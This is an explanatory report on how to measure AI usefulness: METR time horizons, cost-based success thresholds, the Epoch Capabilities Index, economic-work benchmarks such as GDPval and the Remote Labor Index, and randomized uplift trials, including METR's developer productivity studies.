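METR has since added harder tasks to its suite, including much longer and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest results, published on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. That would date a 40-hour capability to 2026, at least for work with checkable answers.

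The models did much worse where success depended on judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. That task therefore has no arrival date yet, whatever success rate is required.

The success rates that companies report for their own work are also much lower than METR's horizons would suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam estimates that AI reaches 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. By these estimates, the ability to do one-hour tasks with 80% success hasn't arrived at either company. By contrast, Naam puts METR's 80% horizon for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at four hours. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских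 задач* (2026), a Russian article on OpenAI's figures, gives success rates of 46% on research tasks of two to four hours and 35% on those of four to eight hours, up from 23% and 13% in March. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved, so the trend is harder to interpret than the current level.

### Choosing a threshold from the costs

The 50% rate is convenient for measurement, but it has no special economic meaning. A better threshold comes from comparing the cost of delegating a task with the cost of doing it by hand. Let *w* be the time a person needs to do the task, *a* the time needed to instruct the AI, and *c* the time needed to check the result. If the check catches every error and the person then redoes failed work from scratch, delegation saves time when:

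*a* + *c* + (1 − *p*)*w* < *w*, or *p* > (*a* + *c*) / *w*

For a one-hour task with 6 minutes of instruction and 12 minutes of checking, the AI needs to succeed only 30% of the time. Some work is almost as slow to check as to do. If checking takes 45 minutes, the required rate is 85%.

Without a check, each failure causes a loss *L*, which is the time needed to discover and repair the damage later. Delegation then saves time when:

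*p* > 1 − (*w* − *a*) / *L*

If an unnoticed mistake wastes nine hours, the same one-hour task requires a 90% success rate. If it wastes 60 hours, the task requires 98.5%. This fits METR's remark that some tasks need success rates of 98% or more to be worth automating, because mistakes are serious and hard to spot.

Checking is still worthwhile after the AI passes the second threshold. If a failure could lose 60 hours, a 12-minute check saves time on average until the AI succeeds about 99.7% of the time. So on the same task, AI can start saving time at a 30% success rate but can't safely replace the checker until about 99.7%. Forecasts that AI will "assist" programmers and that it will "replace" code reviewers may therefore need arrival dates several years apart, even if both are about the same skill.

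The 30% threshold would also make the one-hour date earlier. Lee gives a 50% horizon of 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024. With either of the curve slopes calculated above, o1 would succeed on a little over 40% of one-hour tasks, so it was already good enough for a programmer who could check the work in 12 minutes.

An average success rate can hide large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of cases when they monitored the training of models, but in only 25% when they wrote code for running finished models. With a threshold of 30%, only the first capability has arrived. People who learn which tasks the AI does reliably can delegate only those, and get much better results than the average suggests. Retrying helps only where results vary between attempts, so it doesn't help with the one-third of tasks that GPT-5 failed every time.

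METR has also proposed a measure that doesn't use a success threshold. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper below that budget and more expensive above it. METR tested the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people spend about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models, each given up to $10,000, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300.

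A missing-piece forecast could define arrival by a budget instead of a success rate, so that partial improvements and the cost of failed attempts count. But the human side of the comparison is still weak, because METR based its estimate on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's guesses about the effort behind each improvement. METR calls the result very uncertain.

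## Benchmark scores and tests of paid work as measures of usefulness

After settling on a capability's arrival date, a forecaster still needs measurements of usefulness from before and after it. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, are the cheapest source. But they measure usefulness only indirectly, and many can't support a before-and-after comparison.

### Requirements for a before-and-after comparison

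The same edition of a benchmark has to cover models from both periods, with similar prompts and tools. This requirement rules out many benchmarks. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which describes a price index for AI services, anchors its capability scale on benchmarks that link two eras of models and still distinguish among the recent ones, and only ten qualified.

The models also have to score somewhere in the middle of the benchmark's range. A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Ho, Denain and colleagues observe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that most benchmarks reach this point within years or even months. Scores near zero are just as uninformative. GPT and GPT-2, two early OpenAI models, would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, although GPT-2 is much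 more capable. An ingredient that arrived while scores were at either extreme would barely change them, however much it helped people.

A benchmark is *contaminated* when its questions or answers have got into a model's training data. This is especially harmful in a before-and-after comparison because only a model that finished training after the benchmark came out can have trained on it. Contamination therefore raises the "after" scores and can look exactly like the effect of an ingredient. Researchers can avoid it by keeping the questions private or by writing new ones after both models have finished training.

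SWE-bench Verified is a respected benchmark of 500 real programming issues from open-source projects, but some of its tasks are flawed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, once estimated the share at 5–10%. OpenAI's audit of February 2026, which The Decoder covered in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also found that at least 59.4% of 138 problems that models often failed had tests that reject correct solutions. Those 82 problems are 16% of the whole benchmark, which is more than Epoch AI had estimated. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers write the tests in a pull request (a proposed change to shared code) to check one specific change, so the tests can fail a different solution that works just as well.

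Finally, the benchmark has to respond to the missing ingredient without being built around it. *AI benchmarking has a y-axis problem* notes that a gain of 20 percentage points on a 300-problem version of FrontierMath means 60 more solved problems. The new model may be better at mathematics in general, or the 60 problems may be similar and all require one skill that its predecessor lacked. In the second case, the skill is a real missing ingredient, but its value depends on how often people need it. If 20% of a benchmark's problems require the skill and only 2% of paid tasks do, supplying it could raise the score by 20 points while making only another 2% of paid tasks possible.

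The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. If testers give the model every background document it needs, the scores can't measure the value of long-term memory. Before looking at any results, an analyst can guard against both mistakes by counting how many of the benchmark's tasks need the ingredient.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

Since few benchmarks last long enough, Epoch AI combines many of them into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score. Epoch AI's *Overview* puts the number of benchmarks at 41. The method comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. It relates a model's score on a benchmark, *p*, to three numbers:

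*p* = σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's capability, *b* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point. In an example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model's capability has to rise by about 35 ECI points for its score to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but by only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

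The formula can also be turned round to find capability from a score:

*θ* − *b* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) / *a*

With a slope of 0.1, a score of 73% puts a model 10 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and a score of 27% puts it 10 points below. This is enough to join three hypothetical benchmarks, all with that slope:

| Model | Easy benchmark | Middle benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
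| A | 73% | 27% | Not tested |
| B | Not tested | 73% | 27% |
| C | Not tested | Not tested | 50% |

Model A is 10 points above the easy benchmark and 10 below the middle one, so the middle benchmark is 20 points harder than the easy one. Model B is 10 points above the middle benchmark, which puts it 20 above A, and 10 points below the hard benchmark. Model C is level with the hard benchmark and therefore 30 points above A, although A and C were never tested on the same benchmark.

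Errors can also carry across the joins. If B had seen some of the middle benchmark's answers and scored 88% instead of 73%, B and C would both come out 10 points too high.

Epoch AI has many more overlapping scores, which should dilute such errors, but most possible scores are still missing. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together and reports a margin of error for each model. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. The calculation doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't assume a trend over time.

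Combining benchmarks into one index also removes one kind of false jump. Suppose a model family starts at 2.5% on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 and gains a steady 20 ECI points a year. Its yearly scores will be 2.5%, 16%, 58% and 91%. On that benchmark alone, the second year would look like a breakthrough, while the ECI would show a straight line.

### The missing unit

The zero point and the size of an ECI point are arbitrary. Adding 50 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling all the distances and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

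Epoch AI suggests that the ECI resembles a temperature scale, whose zero and units are arbitrary but on which a ten-degree rise always means the same amount of warming. In theory, then, a gain from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. In *General capability* (2026), Lewis argues that this equality is a result of the method, not a fact about the models. The formula treats a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark as the same gain in capability as a rise from 50% to 73% because Epoch AI chose a particular S-shaped curve. Other curves fit the data about as well, though Lewis thinks changing the curve for all benchmarks at once would make little difference. The more doubtful assumption is that the curves for different benchmarks differ only in position and steepness. Without that assumption, the scores can rank models but can't show how far apart they are.

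How large an advance looks depends on the scale used to measure it. When the ECI was launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 correspond to a sixteenfold increase, and steady growth on the ECI is exponential growth in time horizon. Lewis shows that capability isn't proportional to time horizon, even though time is a natural unit. The 50% horizon more than doubled between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so if capability were proportional to it, that single update would have been a bigger advance than all previous progress in AI.

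How usefulness relates to both scales depends on the task. An autopilot is useless until it is almost perfect, so nearly all of its value comes from the last small gains in reliability. A system that proposes scientific breakthroughs could be enormously valuable even if it usually failed. A forecast of "twice as useful" therefore can't be converted into a number of ECI points.

Epoch AI accepts that the absolute values mean nothing by themselves, but replies that a change in the slope of the trend still indicates faster or slower progress. This holds for sudden changes but not for gradual ones. Suppose the ECI rises by 10 points a year until 1 March and by 20 a year afterwards. If an analyst stretches the scale smoothly, the rates just before and just after that day change by the same factor, so the pace still doubles on 1 March. But a smooth stretch can create or remove a gradual acceleration.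 No stretch can change which of two models is ahead, so the date when someone first surpassed GPT-5 and the number of months that competitors took to catch up stay the same.

Even a sharp bend in the trend is misleading if the scale changes when the ingredient arrives. Lewis thinks this may have happened in 2024, when many new benchmarks in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time as reasoning models. Benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as earlier ones. If the new tests favoured what the new models were good at, some of the ECI's apparent acceleration that year came from the tests. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, because the benchmarks could have become more discriminating while the ECI still measured capability correctly.

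An obvious check would be to recalculate the index using only benchmarks that predate the ingredient. Lewis didn't try this because, with so little data, even a real bend would probably disappear. Its absence would therefore prove little, but finding it would be good evidence that the models had changed.

### Tests built from real work

Researchers have also tried to measure how well AI does work that someone would pay for. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, compares AI models with experienced workers. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on freelance projects. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares automatic scoring of AI-written code with the verdicts of maintainers, who decide which changes a software project accepts.

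| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | METR's merge study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 220 office tasks from 44 occupations | Real projects from freelancing platforms | 95 issues from three SWE-bench Verified projects |
| Judge | Experts in the same occupation | Human evaluators, who decide whether a reasonable client would accept the work | Four active maintainers |
| Comparison | An expert's work on the same task | The freelancer's original work | Automatic tests, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted |
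| Result | The best model matched or beat the expert 47.6% of the time | Agents completed about 2.5% of projects at best | Acceptance was 24 percentage points below the automatic score |

The GDPval and Remote Labor Index results are from autumn 2025, and AI has improved considerably since then. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* includes more recent scores for Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026. Its best score on investment-banking tasks, such as building financial models and valuing companies, was 55.7%. The tasks and scoring rules differ from GDPval's, so this figure doesn't show how much GDPval scores have risen.

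The 220 published GDPval tasks come from a full set of 1,320, which take an expert seven hours on average and in some cases weeks. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. The judges compared unlabelled files, but they could sometimes guess from the style which were the AI's, and Grok's files occasionally included its name. Two human judges agreed 71% of the time, so a difference of a few points between models may not mean much.

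Patwardhan and colleagues also varied the models' reasoning effort, which makes GDPval especially useful for testing reasoning as a missing ingredient. Both o3 and GPT-5 did better with more reasoning. Prompting GPT-5 to check its files carefully raised its win rate by 5 percentage points without any change to the model. An analyst comparing models from before and after a capability's arrival therefore has to use the same prompts or prompt each model equally carefully.

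In METR's study, the maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They also reviewed human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of those. To adjust for inconsistency in the reviews, METR divided the acceptance rates for AI-written changes by this figure, so a model with a raw rate of 34% has an adjusted rate of 50%. The adjustment reduced the gap between the automatic score and the acceptance rate from 35 percentage points to 24, but about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests would still not have been accepted.

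METR's evidence about the trend is much weaker. Acceptance seemed to be improving more slowly than the automatic score, by 9.6 percentage points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR looked only at models that had been the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points and the standard error rose to 12.1. The study therefore gives good reason to discount a SWE-bench score, but doesn't establish whether the discount changed when a new ingredient arrived. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and METR warns that newer ones might do better.

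### How high scores can coexist with little acceptable work

The 47.6% and 2.5% results are both for paid work done on computers, and they date from the same autumn. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* attributes the gap to differences in the tasks' content and context. GDPval supplied the full context in the prompt and asked for one finished product. It excluded work that depends on communication between people or on extensive unwritten knowledge, and it found that the models did worse with less context.

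Whole projects can also combine many such products, and the risk of failure then grows with each one, as it did in the 20-step job. If a project has five independent parts and an AI has a 47.6% chance of matching an expert on each, it will match the expert on all five only 2.4% of the time (0.476⁵). No one has shown that freelance projects divide up this way, so the closeness to 2.5% is a coincidence, but the calculation shows that the two results needn't conflict.

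The standards for judging the work also differ. Automatic tests check whether code behaves as intended in the cases they cover. METR's maintainers also rejected changes that broke other code, ignored the project's conventions or were too verbose. If a model passes the tests on 80% of issues and maintainers accept half of those solutions, its acceptance rate is 40%. GDPval's judges ranked a model's work against a human's, and a client might reject both even if they were equally good.

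A low acceptance rate can also understate usefulness, because a maintainer may reject code for a fault that takes two minutes to fix. A human programmer would normally get feedback and try again, but METR gave the models only one attempt. It expects that better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a change as successful if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. Scores were still only about half of those from the automatic tests, so minor faults don't seem to explain most of the gap. Delegating work to a model and checking the result can still be worthwhile at modest success rates, and Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that it could save experts time and money on GDPval tasks.

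### Matching the test to the forecast

| Forecast | Suitable measure | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| An ingredient will speed up general AI progress | ECI, for the date of a sharp change | No unit of usefulness, and no account of price or speed |
| AI will do well-specified office tasks better | GDPval | Hides the value of finding or remembering context |
| AI will complete whole freelance projects | Remote Labor Index | Launch scores were close to zero |
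| AI will write code that teams can use | Maintainers' reviews alongside automatic tests | Expensive, and standards may change as AI writes more code |

Epoch AI publishes separate indices for fields such as maths and software, but its *Domain-specific ECI* warns that they can't be used to assess long-term trends. A forecaster interested in coding should therefore choose a few coding benchmarks in advance and test the older and newer models on them with the same set-up. A forecaster who uses any version of the ECI should also save the data, because Epoch AI's estimates for old models can change when it adds new results.

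GDPval would be a poor test of the long-term memory forecast because its prompts already contain what the model would have to remember. Freelance projects are closer to work that clients accept, but a test based on them would have to run over several sessions and include costs. The low starting score also makes a doubling easy to reach, since a rise from 2.5% to 5% takes only one more success in every 40 projects. The forecaster should therefore require a minimum gain in percentage points as well as a multiple.

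No existing test supports a forecast about the whole economy. *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work* reports that, of the benchmarks compared, GDPval covered the largest share of work activities (47.8%), and that all of them together covered 56.5%. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and Mercor's test to go along with real utility. They also warn that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could take over entire digital professions.

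Many forecasts can come true without AI taking over any whole task. According to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*, people who use AI for work still mostly use it for part of a task. To measure what those people gain, researchers have to compare their work with and without AI.

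## Randomized trials of people working with and without AI

A randomized trial can measure *uplift*, how much access to AI changes people's speed or output. Researchers randomly choose who works with AI, or which tasks people do with it, and compare the results.

### What a coin flip settles

Suppose that half of a programmer's tasks take one hour and the other half take three, and that AI makes no difference to either. The programmer prefers to use AI for easy work, and uses it for 80% of the short tasks and 20% of the long ones. The tasks done with AI will average 1.4 hours and the rest 2.6 hours, so AI will seem to save 46% of the time. If a coin flip decides when to use AI, both groups of tasks will average about two hours and the false saving will disappear. The coin flip also balances factors nobody thought to record, such as how tired the programmer was.

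A trial's result applies to one set of people, tasks and tools at one date. If AI cuts a two-hour task to 90 minutes, the 30 minutes saved reflect everything the AI can do, and a newly added ingredient might account for all of that or none of it. Repeating the trial after the ingredient arrives measures the change in uplift, but other things may also have changed between the trials, and randomizing within each trial doesn't control for them. A pair of METR trials with programmers illustrates this problem.

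### METR's 2025 trial

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers to do 246 real tasks on large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour. The developers listed bugs to fix and features to add, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI. When they could, most used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI.

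Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The gap in the raw averages was larger, 34%, because the AI group happened to get slightly harder tasks. Random assignment balances the groups only on average, and with 246 tasks a noticeable imbalance can remain. Becker and colleagues corrected for this using the developers' own estimates of how long each task would take without AI.

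The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%, which was 39 percentage points from the measured result. Experts in economics and machine learning did worse, predicting cuts of 39% and 38%. The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, so they weren't simply bad at estimating. AI also didn't slow them down on the third of tasks where they expected it to help most. They had some idea of where AI would help, but greatly overestimated how much. Therefore, a user's strong impression that a new feature has made AI much more useful is poor evidence about the size of the gain.

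A slowdown is odd in a trial where people could ignore the AI whenever it got in the way. Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five:

- The developers were too optimistic about AI and may have overused it.
- They already knew their projects very well.
- The projects were large and complicated.
- The AI was unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.
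- The AI lacked the unwritten knowledge that the developers relied on.

The trial was too small to establish how much each one mattered. Becker and colleagues still found a slowdown when they measured time from screen recordings instead of the developers' reports. But their result applies to experts working on mature code, and they warn that AI might well speed up people starting new projects or working on unfamiliar ones.

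The trial also can't serve as a baseline for measuring the effect of reasoning, because developers already used Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mode in a quarter of the recordings that METR labelled from tasks with AI allowed. Comparing those tasks with the others wouldn't isolate the effect either, because the developers chose when to turn reasoning on.

### The follow-up

METR began a second round in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted over 800 tasks from 143 projects. The results came out in February (METR 2026). The standard errors below are the width of each confidence interval divided by 3.92.

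| Group | Change in task time with AI | 95% margin of error | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 developers, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer | 9.4 points |
| 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 12.0 points |
| 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 6.1 points |

METR considers these later figures unreliable, mainly because people had become unwilling to work without AI. Some developers refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Lowering pay to $50 an hour probably made these problems worse.

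The missing tasks are likely to be the ones where AI helps most, so METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. The bias could be considerable. If AI cuts working time by 4% on the tasks developers submit and by 50% on the ones they withhold, and they withhold 40% of their tasks, the true saving is about 22%, assuming the tasks are of similar length. Nobody knows the real numbers, because 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld any tasks, not the share of tasks withheld.

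*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) tried to estimate the bias from missing tasks and developers using the published data. It found a 6% time saving overall, and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour. TFD then made a rough adjustment, assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest measured gains. This raised the overall figure to 20%. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favoured large savings, but 20% isn't an upper limit, because the withheld tasks may be very different from the submitted ones. For example, they could include a 20-hour job that AI could do in two hours, a saving of 90%.

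Some of this selection bias was already present in the first round, though METR saw it increase a lot in the second. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a first-round participant describes holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to do without AI.

Measuring task time was also difficult because developers who used AI agents often worked on something else while an agent ran. Suppose a task takes 50 minutes by hand. With an agent it takes 60 minutes from start to finish, but the developer spends 40 of those on other work. The task then takes 20% longer to finish but 60% less of the developer's time. A trial that lets each participant decide which time to record can average the two measures together.

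### Comparing the two rounds

The change from 19% longer to 18% shorter is 37 percentage points. Assuming the rounds are independent, its standard error is √(9.4² + 12.0²), or about 15 points, and its 95% confidence interval is 7 to 67 points. METR's method estimates the ratio of task time with AI to task time without it. That ratio fell from 1.19 to 0.82, or by 31%, with a confidence interval of about 5% to 50%.

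So the data favour a real improvement but provide very little information about its size. The calculation also compares ten returning developers with all 16 of the original group. If the six who left had been unusually slow with AI, their absence would account for part of the measured improvement. Comparing the same ten people in both rounds would be better, and METR has published the data for both. The change was smaller among the new developers, at 23 points, but many of them worked on smaller and newer projects, where AI may already have been useful in early 2025.

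Even a precise estimate of 37 points wouldn't show that any one ingredient caused the change. Between the rounds, Anthropic and OpenAI released better models, and more developers adopted coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Participants also had more practice with AI and submitted different tasks for less pay. The change is therefore consistent with either agents or better reasoning having been the missing ingredient.

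Two measurements also can't distinguish a sudden advance from steady progress, because either would produce a change between the rounds. METR has no comparable trial from before 2025 to show the earlier trend.

### Trials that vary the model

Researchers can avoid having to date a capability's arrival by giving different people different AI systems at the same time. Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) did this with law students in *AI-Powered Lawyering*. Some students used OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model, some used Vincent AI, a legal tool that retrieves sources and bases its answers on them, and others had no AI. The sample was 127 students, according to Empirical Economics of AI's dataset listing *Schwarcz AI-Powered Lawyering 2025*, which carries a warning about possible errors.

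Both tools improved the quality of the work, and productivity rose by 50% to 130% on five of the six tasks. The o1-preview model made the students' analysis deeper, while Vincent AI didn't increase the number of invented facts and cases. This is good evidence that a reasoning model was useful to law students, but it doesn't measure the value of reasoning. That would have required another group using a similar model without reasoning, such as GPT-4o. Schwarcz and colleagues note that earlier research on GPT-4 hadn't found such improvements in quality, but this compares separate trials and has the same weakness as METR's two rounds.

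They also suggest that combining retrieval with reasoning could bring larger gains. A trial could test this by comparing four groups, which would use a basic model, the same model with reasoning, with retrieval, and with both. If reasoning saved 10 minutes when added to the basic model but 30 minutes when added to the one with retrieval, the two ingredients would be complements, as missing-ingredient forecasts assume. Such a trial is expensive, though, because detecting a difference between two savings takes about four times as many tasks as detecting one saving of the same size.

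Two larger trials assigned people to one of 13 language models or to no AI. The first, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), had 300 professional translators complete 1,800 short tasks. Access to a model cut the average time per task from about 10 minutes to 7. Each tenfold increase in a model's training computation cut the time by another 12.3% and also improved the translations. This reduction in time was 21.1% for slower translators and 4.9% for faster ones, so the choice of participants can change the apparent value of a better model several times over.

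The second trial, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), covered more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Its main result is that each year of model progress cuts task time by 8%. But Merali calculated this by treating the people without AI as if they had used a model from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. The 8% therefore mixes the benefit of having AI at all with the benefit of having a newer model.

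Placing the group without AI at month 0 can create a trend where none exists. Suppose there are three equal groups, one without AI, one with a model from month 12 and one with a model from month 24. If both models cut task time by 15%, a line fitted through the three groups will still show task time falling by about 8% a year. Merali's data may also contain a real trend, but the evidence for it is weak. Among people who had AI, a tenfold increase in computation cut task time by about 6%, with a margin of error from a 16% cut to a 6% increase.

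The choice of outcome also matters in this trial. Access to AI raised basic earnings per minute by 81%, but it cut the average task time by only 143 seconds, from about 27 minutes, a difference within the margin of error. Both results can be true because a few very fast finishes can greatly raise average earnings per minute. At $15 a task, two tasks of 25 minutes each earn $0.60 a minute. If one instead takes 5 minutes and the other 45, the average time is the same, but average earnings per minute rise to $1.67. A forecaster who hasn't chosen the measure in advance could report either a huge gain or no clear gain.

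Merali also had the models do some of the analytical tasks alone, and graders marked all of the work on the same seven-point scale. People without AI averaged 3.5. The models' own scores rose by about half a point for each tenfold increase in computation, and the best scored above 6. People working with AI averaged about 4.3 whichever model they used, so they improved the output of weak models but made the output of strong ones worse. In a case like this, an ingredient could greatly improve what a model can do without improving the quality of its users' work.

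AI helped much less with tasks that required several steps with outside tools, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, than with analytical tasks. Merali suggests that the multi-step tasks may be harder to speed up, but the participants were using text chatbots with limited access to tools. The small gains are at least as good evidence that the chatbots lacked something the tasks needed.

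### When a trial is too small

A trial's *power* is its chance of detecting a real effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete a set of biology tasks. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading AI models. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

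The trial had so few successes that it could detect only very large effects, so its result doesn't prove that AI didn't help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without it. They estimate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The margin of error runs from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

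Other measures from the same trial were more informative. With AI, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% without it, and they succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues split the work into 22 steps, the AI group was ahead on 21. A pooled analysis, which they designed after seeing how few people had finished, suggests that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, though the margin of error includes no effect. A forecaster can avoid having too few people finish by choosing an outcome that about half of the participants will achieve, or one that gives credit for partial progress, and by running a pilot to check.

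The available models also changed during the trial. Participants got GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, and the trial ended on 22 August. This made the trial more realistic, but if the AI group had done much better, no one could have told which models caused the improvement.

### A trial for one ingredient

The forecast that long-term memory is the missing piece makes a good example, because developers can switch memory off without changing the rest of a model. The trial would have three groups:

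| Group | What people use | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A model with memory | Against group 2, the value of memory |
| 2 | The same model with memory off; people can paste in their own notes | Against group 3, the uplift that AI already provided |
| 3 | No AI | The baseline for total uplift |

Groups 1 and 2 work in the same weeks, so the researchers don't need to estimate what would have happened anyway. They should keep the same model version throughout and have the AI attempt the tasks alone, both with and without memory. If memory improves the model's results when it works alone but doesn't improve its users' results, people aren't making use of what the model can do.

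The researchers should write the tasks in advance, so that participants can't hold any back. METR is considering fixed tasks for the same reason. To test memory, each person could work through ten two-hour tasks on one unfamiliar project over several weeks, with later tasks drawing on earlier ones. This would be less realistic, because participants wouldn't know the project as deeply as the developers in METR's first study knew theirs. Graders should mark the work's quality without knowing which group produced it, and participants should log their own working minutes separately from an agent's running time.

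Group 3 drives volunteers away because its members must work without AI. Many developers who won't give up AI would probably accept a version without memory, so the researchers can ask volunteers beforehand whether they would work without AI. They then assign those who refuse to group 1 or 2 by coin flip, and everyone else to one of the three groups at random. If the researchers analyse these two sets of volunteers separately and combine the results, they can use everyone in groups 1 and 2 to estimate the effect of memory.

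METR's first trial provides a rough basis for the sample size. On a logarithmic scale, its margin of 2% to 39% implies a standard error of 0.079. With 136 tasks in one group and 110 in the other, the spread of task times after adjusting for difficulty is:

σ = 0.079 / √(1/136 + 1/110) = 0.62

For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs *n* tasks:

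*n* = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln *r*)²

Here *r* is the ratio of task times in the two groups, so a 20% saving means *r* = 0.8.

| True saving from the ingredient | Tasks in each group |
|---|---|
| 10% | 540 |
| 20% | 120 |
| 30% | 47 |
| 50% | 13 |

These numbers hold only if every task is independent. In the memory trial, each person has to stay in one group, because switching memory on and off between tasks would disrupt the model's memory. Ten tasks by the same person give less information than ten tasks by ten people. If the correlation between one person's tasks is 0.1, the number of tasks needed rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. Detecting a 20% saving would take 228 tasks per group, which means 23 people per group and 69 in all. At two hours a task and METR's original $150 an hour, paying them would cost about $207,000.

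A forecast of a large gain is much easier to refute than a forecast of a small one. If a trial of this size measured a 20% time saving, the confidence interval would run from about 7% to 32%. Doubling people's speed requires a 50% saving, so the trial would rule out a doubling for those people and tasks. The memory forecast was for a doubling per dollar, which would be even harder to reach once the cost of the AI is included, if both versions cost the same to run.

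## Comparing groups that gained or lost access at different times

If some people got access to a capability later than others, or lost it, researchers can use the people without access to estimate how those with access would have done without it. This is an alternative to a randomized trial, which can't be run on a release that has already happened.

### Difference-in-differences

Suppose one team gets an AI tool and another doesn't. The table gives the number of reports that each finishes in a week.

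| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team that gets the tool | 20 | 27 | +7 |
| Team without it | 16 | 19 | +3 |

The first team improved by 7 reports, and the second improved by 3 without the tool. *Difference-in-differences* subtracts the second change from the first, which gives an effect of 4. Comparing only the teams' final results would have given 8, because the first team was already 4 reports ahead at the start.

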